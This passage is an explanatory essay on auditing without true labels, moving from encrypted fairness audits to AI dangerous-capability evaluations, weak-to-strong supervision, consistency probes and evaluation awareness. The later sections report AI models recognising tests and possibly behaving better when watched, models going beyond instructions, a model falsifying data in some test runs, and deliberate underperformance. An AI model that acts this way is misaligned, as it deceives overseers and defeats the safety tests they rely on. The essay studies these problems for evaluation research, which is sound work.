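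People may be more willing to give this information to a trusted third party than to the company that is judging them. But Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) point out in *Blind Justice* that someone could still steal the data from the third party, and that the company has to hand over its model, which it may regard as a trade secret. In Europe, Article 4a's ban on sharing the data is another obstacle.

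### Computing on answers that nobody can read

Kilbertus and colleagues propose splitting each answer between the company and a regulator so that neither can read it. A customer codes her answer as a number, subtracts a random number from it, and sends the result to the company and the random number to the regulator. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as on a clock.

For example, if the limit is 100, three approved applicants might answer 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means membership of group b. They choose the random numbers 37, 82 and 5.

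| | First applicant | Second applicant | Third applicant | Sum, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Company receives | 64 | 18 | 96 | 78 |
| Regulator receives | 37 | 82 | 5 | 24 |

Each party holds numbers that look random, but 78 and 24 add up to 102, which wraps around to 2, the number of approved applicants from group b. Longer calculations of this kind, known as secure multi-party computation, can check a model against a fairness rule, or train one to satisfy it, without revealing the model to the regulator.

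A company could pass the check and then use a different model. To prevent this, the regulator keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model. A customer who is refused a loan can ask the regulator to confirm that the approved model would have given the same answer.

The scheme assumes that the company and the regulator follow the rules and don't collude, because together they could reconstruct every answer. Encryption also protects only the answers people give and doesn't correct for missing ones, so the audit will be wrong if rejected applicants mostly decline to state their race.

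Companies have adopted parts of this idea. Meta (2021) announced a voluntary survey of Instagram users' race. The polling company YouGov would ask the questions, and three universities and the technology company Oasis Labs would act as outside "data facilitators". Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes the project, which launched in July 2022 using secure multi-party computation. Airbnb measures racial differences in how often hosts accept guests, and an outside organisation estimates the guests' race.

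LinkedIn had an encrypted system in regular use by June 2026. One team holds the race data and another holds the results of the AI system under test. An audit works as follows:

1. The first team calculates BISG probabilities for members and combines them with the survey answers, after randomly changing about 5% of those answers to protect the people who gave them.
2. Both teams encrypt their data and match the records without revealing whose they are.
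3. The first team calculates weighted averages for each racial group on the encrypted results, using a form of encryption that allows addition.
4. The second team decrypts only the group averages, and the system deletes the individual data and the keys.

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) sets out the design rules and states that members can opt out. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the safeguard against collusion is the company's own governance rather than an independent regulator.

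LinkedIn found low bias in the two ranking systems that Osoba and colleagues describe. It treats groups as different only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, which is a lenient test for small groups because their intervals are wide. In one of the audits, the recommendations for every racial group scored below 80% of the system's average on its full test data. The researchers think this is because the audit had to leave out members outside the United States, where BISG doesn't apply, and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

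A more basic weakness is that the audit uses the weighted estimate, which has all the error that Chen and colleagues identified. LinkedIn checked its encrypted calculations on artificial data designed so that race was unrelated to the outcome. This is a good test of the arithmetic, but it can't reveal the estimate's error, because the weighted estimate is always accurate when race and the outcome are unrelated. Osoba and colleagues list calibrating BISG for LinkedIn's own members as future work.

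### How many labels an audit needs

The number of true labels depends mostly on the size of the gap that the audit has to detect. If the two groups' approval rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard formula is

labels per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

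| Approval rates | Gap | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 5 points | 1,530 |
| 60% and 58% | 2 points | 9,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. These figures assume that the auditor can find equal numbers from both groups. If the group with the 55% approval rate makes up a tenth of a random sample, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 8,600 labels in total instead of 3,060. Detecting a gap in true-positive rates takes still more, because only qualified applicants count. If one applicant in five is qualified, the auditor has to label five times as many people.

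Checking for leakage takes fewer labels. With two groups of equal size, the developer needs nearly 800 test labels to distinguish a probe that is right 55% of the time from one at chance, plus separate labels to train the probe.

Audits should also report more than the gap. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that readers need a baseline to tell whether a result changed because of missing labels or normal variation between audits. It also recommends breaking down the overall result, because making a model worse for everyone can shrink the gap.

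These sample sizes don't account for people who choose not to answer. At LinkedIn's response rate of 6%, an auditor would have to ask about 25,500 people in a group to get 1,530 answers, and those answers could still be badly unrepresentative. Asking more people would not fix that if the same kinds of people kept declining. A few hundred people chosen at random, with repeated efforts to reach each of them, would probably give a better audit than thousands of volunteers.

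## Capabilities that evaluators cannot measure directly

Loan applicants know their own race, so a few hundred reliable answers from them can settle an audit of loan decisions, even if the lender isn't allowed to ask. When an AI company wants to know whether its model could help someone make a virus more contagious, the missing label is a fact about the model that possibly nobody knows. Testers may not be allowed to write the question down, may not know enough to judge the answer, or may fail to get the model to show what it can do.

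Researchers have tried many of the same substitutes for missing labels here as they have for race and gender. They ask about related knowledge, train on labels from an unreliable supervisor, or look for patterns in the model's own answers.

### Questions that are safe to publish

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is the best-known set of substitute questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

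Publishing dangerous questions would help the people the benchmark is supposed to hinder, so its questions cover closely related knowledge instead. Some cover precursors, such as published research on making existing viruses more transmissible, which comes before designing new ones. Others cover neighbouring topics in chemistry, or components such as the part of a cyberweapon that triggers it. The team removed every question an expert flagged as sensitive.

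Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. A high score is less informative, because a model can recall the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. WMDP is therefore more useful for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one. Ruling one out requires questions that cover the main dangers, but the researchers say that some areas of biology are too sensitive even to list, so outsiders can't tell what is missing.

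They also used the benchmark to test CUT, an unlearning method that works like RMU but replaces the random direction with one meant to represent ignorance. CUT finds this direction by subtracting the model's representation of the prompt "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from its representation of "You are a novice at bioterrorism".

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
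|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

General knowledge held up well overall, but Zephyr's scores on ordinary virology and computer security questions fell a lot.

The team used the 122 biology questions it had removed as too sensitive to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, a check that is rarely possible. Both models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence for the proxy, but it is limited to two models and one method, and with 122 questions a score near 30% has a standard error of about 4 points. CUT's training data included the papers behind the public biology questions, and the private questions came from the same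 writing process and probably drew on similar papers, so the check provides little evidence about hazards in other areas.

A low score after unlearning may also be easy to reverse. Linear probes on the unlearned models did only slightly better than guessing, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that CUT had not merely hidden the knowledge. But Shilov and colleagues later reversed RMU easily, which suggests that this kind of unlearning can leave much of the knowledge in the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT does not stop people from retraining a model they can download.

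### Newer tests of dangerous biology

WMDP is still a common test for unlearning. *ICCU* (2026), for example, uses a slightly smaller version with 1,273 biology questions. But WMDP is much less useful for judging how dangerous a leading model is, because models such as Qwen3.5 already answer most of the biology questions correctly, which leaves little room to show further progress.

Newer tests ask for work instead of facts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model of November 2026. (A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety.)

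- Bio-Probe gives the model a hypothesis and asks how likely an experiment is to support it. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It scores the methods on data the model has not seen, and grades their novelty separately.
- A test from Sequitur Research asks the model to carry out laboratory work in simulation, including changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones.

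Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench partly solve the problem of judging an answer that no evaluator knows. Bio-Probe checks the model's answers against experimental results, and EUREKA-Bench checks them against unseen data, so neither requires an expert who understands the subject better than the model. Because the Bio-Probe results are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have memorised them. But 21 results is a very small sample. If each supplied one yes-or-no question and the model got 70% right, the standard error would be 10 percentage points.

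All three are still proxies. A model that can edit a harmless organism can probably edit some dangerous ones, but the dangerous ones may need extra steps that the test doesn't include.

Safeguards also make a model's knowledge hard to measure, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. For GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its biology tests to get a cautious estimate of the model's ability. Outside testers can get a better estimate if the developer gives them a version that does not refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compares several versions of the model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological ability.

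SecureBio also found that an early version of the model, with the external classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After it reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. A change like this affects which requests the model refuses, but it isn't evidence that the model knows less.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Suppose evaluators can judge ordinary chemistry but not chemistry more advanced than their own. They might train the model on the answers they can judge, mistakes included, and hope that it applies its greater knowledge elsewhere. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 and in which a small model plays the part of the human supervisor:

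1. Train a small model on true labels and measure its accuracy. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, train a larger model on those labels, and measure the accuracy of this student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

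If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

A student model can outperform its supervisor when the supervisor's mistakes are random, for the same reason that linear erasure can survive random label noise. Suppose the supervisor is right about 80% of 1,000 answers and its 200 mistakes follow no pattern. The simplest rule that fits the labels is then the correct one, and a large model may already have learned most of it in pretraining. If the supervisor instead always approves wrong answers that sound expert, a rule of approving whatever sounds expert may fit the labels better than the truth does, in which case training favors that rule. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training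 loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. This helps the student ignore its supervisor's mistakes, but it can also reinforce the student's own mistakes.

Two papers from 2025 suggest that the method is least reliable where evaluators would most want to use it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested image classifiers when the supervisor was trained on one kind of data and had to label another. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* found larger gains when the two models were closer in ability. A 7-billion-parameter model improved much more with a supervisor of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. People supervising a model that knows far more than they do would be in the position of the smaller supervisor. More encouragingly, the same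 paper found that larger students learned more from their supervisors.

Calculating PGR requires true labels for the ceiling and for every score, so researchers can measure it only on questions whose answers somebody knows. They have to assume that the same pattern holds for questions nobody can judge. If a model trained on weak labels solves a problem that its supervisors could not, and an experiment confirms the solution, the model has the ability, but a failure would not show that the ability is missing.

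### Looking for answers that fit together

When no one can supply labels, evaluators can look inside the model for something that behaves like knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS turns each question into a pair, such as "Is iron a metal? Yes" and "Is iron a metal? No", and records the model's representation of each version. It then trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true. The probe receives no correct answers. Training minimises

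[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the first term perfectly. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no", the loss is 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13. Probabilities of 1 and 0 bring it to zero.

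A probe that tracks the truth would do very well on this test, but so would many other probes. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features satisfy it. The table compares a probe for truth with one that only detects whether a question is about bananas. Each cell gives *p*(yes) and *p*(no).

| Question | Truth probe | Banana probe |
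|---|---|---|
| Are bananas fruit? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are bananas metal? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is iron a metal? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is iron a fruit? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss, although the banana probe is wrong half the time. A probe that reverses every answer the truth probe gives also has zero loss. One question with a known answer would rule out the reversed probe, but the banana probe would pass if that question were the first or the last.

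Similarly, in *ZIN*, inputs and task labels alone could not identify the right feature. Whether the mistake happens in practice depends on which features stand out in the model's representations. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, unsupervised methods sometimes found a different prominent feature instead of knowledge, much as AMSAL found sentiment when its users were looking for race. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is imitating would know, since a character's false beliefs, such as a flat-earther's, can also be consistent.

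### Letting the model label its own data

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses consistency to produce training labels. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for labels that obey simple logical rules and that the model can predict from one another. If the task is to compare two answers, for instance, A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The version for large datasets works as follows:

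1. The pretrained model labels every example.
2. Where labels contradict each other, the method keeps the most probable consistent combination.
3. It splits the examples into several parts, keeping logically related ones together.
4. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the labels in all the other parts, uses that copy to relabel the part, and fixes any new contradictions.
5. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats steps 3 to 5.

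The relabelling favours answers that follow a common pattern. Suppose the model can predict each of ten labels from the others with probability 0.9 under one set of labels and 0.6 under another. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.35 for the first set and 0.006 for the second, so the first is far more coherent.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that, on tasks where researchers could check the results, ICM and related methods have matched training on true labels. The paper explains this by treating the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which patterns are likely. A set of labels is coherent if it can be described briefly using this prior, so looking for coherence guards against overfitting. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available because it was trained on the largest sample of data.

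This explains why ICM can avoid the banana problem when the model already understands the task fairly well. Its first labels come from the model's reading of the questions, which favours the truth over an unrelated feature. But coherence can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model always prefers the longer of two answers, its labels contain no contradictions and are very easy to predict, so they could score higher than the true labels on both of ICM's criteria.

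ICM could help evaluators draw out dangerous knowledge they had missed, but the answers could be coherent and still wrong, so somebody has to check a few of them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* similarly calls the search for coherence unsupervised but the full training process semi-supervised.

### When a model recognises a test

Sometimes a model should not know that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A model that notices may be more careful than it would be in real use, or more reckless if it thinks its actions can't hurt anyone. Either way, the result no longer shows how it would normally behave.

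The developer can label which conversations are tests but has no label for what the model believes, which may be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

Most estimates of how often a model recognises tests come from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The problem became widely known with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Nolan (2025) writes in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's system card reported that the model often recognised tests, and that the model told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

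OpenAI tried to make its tests of GPT-6 Astra harder to recognise by basing them on real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had the new model continue from there while another model imitated the software tools. Separately, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested the model in six artificial settings. The table shows how often the models' reasoning contained signs of awareness of being tested.

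| Setting | Model | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

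The replayed tasks clearly raised less suspicion than Apollo's tests. The figure for the original work is not a fair baseline for Astra, because several models did that work and Astra might suspect a test more often even when there isn't one.

For this reason, OpenAI puts more trust in a second estimate. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and replayed versions of a task and asked which was real. This works much like a probe with true labels. Sol chose the replay 42.6% of the time and the original 57.4% of the time. If it could not tell them apart, it would have chosen each 50% of the time, so the leakage was 7.4 points.

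However, this measures what Sol can detect, and Astra, the more capable model, may detect more. Sol also had an advantage because it saw both versions side by side, while Astra saw only one. These errors bias the figure in opposite directions, and it does not show which is larger.

### Awareness that never reaches the page

Evaluators who read a model's reasoning miss any awareness of being evaluated that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic chose the main case studies in one of its audits from transcripts where the model never mentioned an evaluation, but warned that this was far from enough to show that the model was unaware of one. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task itself, and warns that it may not remain visible in the chain of thought as training continues. If later models mention evaluations less often,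 they may be noticing them less or only writing about them less.

OpenAI checked whether Astra behaved better in the replayed tasks because of awareness, stated in its output, that it was being tested. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer after the researchers removed the tasks in which either model showed signs of awareness. This suggests that Astra's good behaviour wasn't limited to tasks where it said it was being tested, but awareness it didn't state could still have had an effect.

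That effect could be large. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Suppose the model never does this when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *s* of them. Then

rate when unaware = 0.17% / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 41.1%, the share of Apollo's samples with spoken awareness at very high effort, the rate is 0.29%. If the model silently recognised 99% of the tests, the rate would be 17%. If awareness makes no difference to its behaviour, the rate is 0.17%. As with the partial identification of approval gaps, the observed data fit a wide range of answers, and running the same test another 10,000 times would not narrow that range.

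Overall, Apollo likewise did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, given the high awareness and only three days of testing. It had said much the same about Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026, in a system card passage that Ivanov quotes on the forum LessWrong.

The problem has grown since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models always know when they are being tested. The published percentages don't establish that, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding how much to trust a reassuring test result.

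In principle, a developer could treat "this is a test" as a guarded attribute. They could train a probe to separate tests from real conversations, erase the direction it finds, and see whether the model behaves differently. Labels would be readily available, but the probe would learn any difference between the two sets, such as invented company names or unusually tidy files, whether or not the model uses it to detect tests. If the behaviour stayed the same, the model might still be detecting tests in some way that the linear probe missed. Replaying real work avoids some of these problems by removing obvious clues from the test itself, but others remain, as with gender in biographies.

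### Where the comparison with race breaks down

A surname gives the same clue about race whether or not an auditor is looking at it, and because a proxy's errors don't depend on the audit, a few hundred true labels can help to correct them. By contrast, a model's errors in a test may not carry over to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Using several tests may not help, because a model that recognises all of them may behave unusually in all of them, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. Models can also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI notes is hard to distinguish from inability from a model's behaviour alone.

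Tests of whether a model can do something also usually err in one direction, by missing an ability the model has, whereas a lender's guessed labels can make a racial gap look too large or too small. A model rarely solves a hard problem by accident, so a success shows that it has the ability. A failure shows only that this prompt, with this amount of time and training, did not bring the ability out. The best score anyone has achieved is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

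The bound can be far too low. RMU greatly reduced Qwen3.5's score on WMDP biology, but ordinary fine-tuning brought most of it back, and the score after REX rose again too. An evaluator who had tested the model only before the fine-tuning would have badly underestimated what it could do. The time testers have and the versions they get matter for the same reason. SecureBio had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, while a criminal group with a stolen copy could spend months testing it.

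Finally, an average says little about danger. In lending, a gap of one percentage point is a smaller problem than a gap of ten. But one dangerous skill can matter more than thousands of harmless gaps in a model's knowledge. After CUT, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on WMDP biology, which looks close to guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest,

score = *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*)

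so a score of 29.3% is what a model would get if it knew 5.7% of the answers outright, or about 87 of the 1,520 questions. It might instead know a little about many of them. The score can't distinguish these cases, and which 87 it knew could matter a great deal.

Worst-group accuracy comes closer to what evaluators need, but it requires a list of groups, and nobody has a complete list of dangerous skills. Random testing is a poor way to find these skills. If a model can do serious harm with one in 1,000 tasks, a random set of 300 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none of the harmful ones, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 tasks. Experts do better by testing the routes to a weapon that worry them most, but a model that can invent new methods in biology may find a route they haven't thought of.
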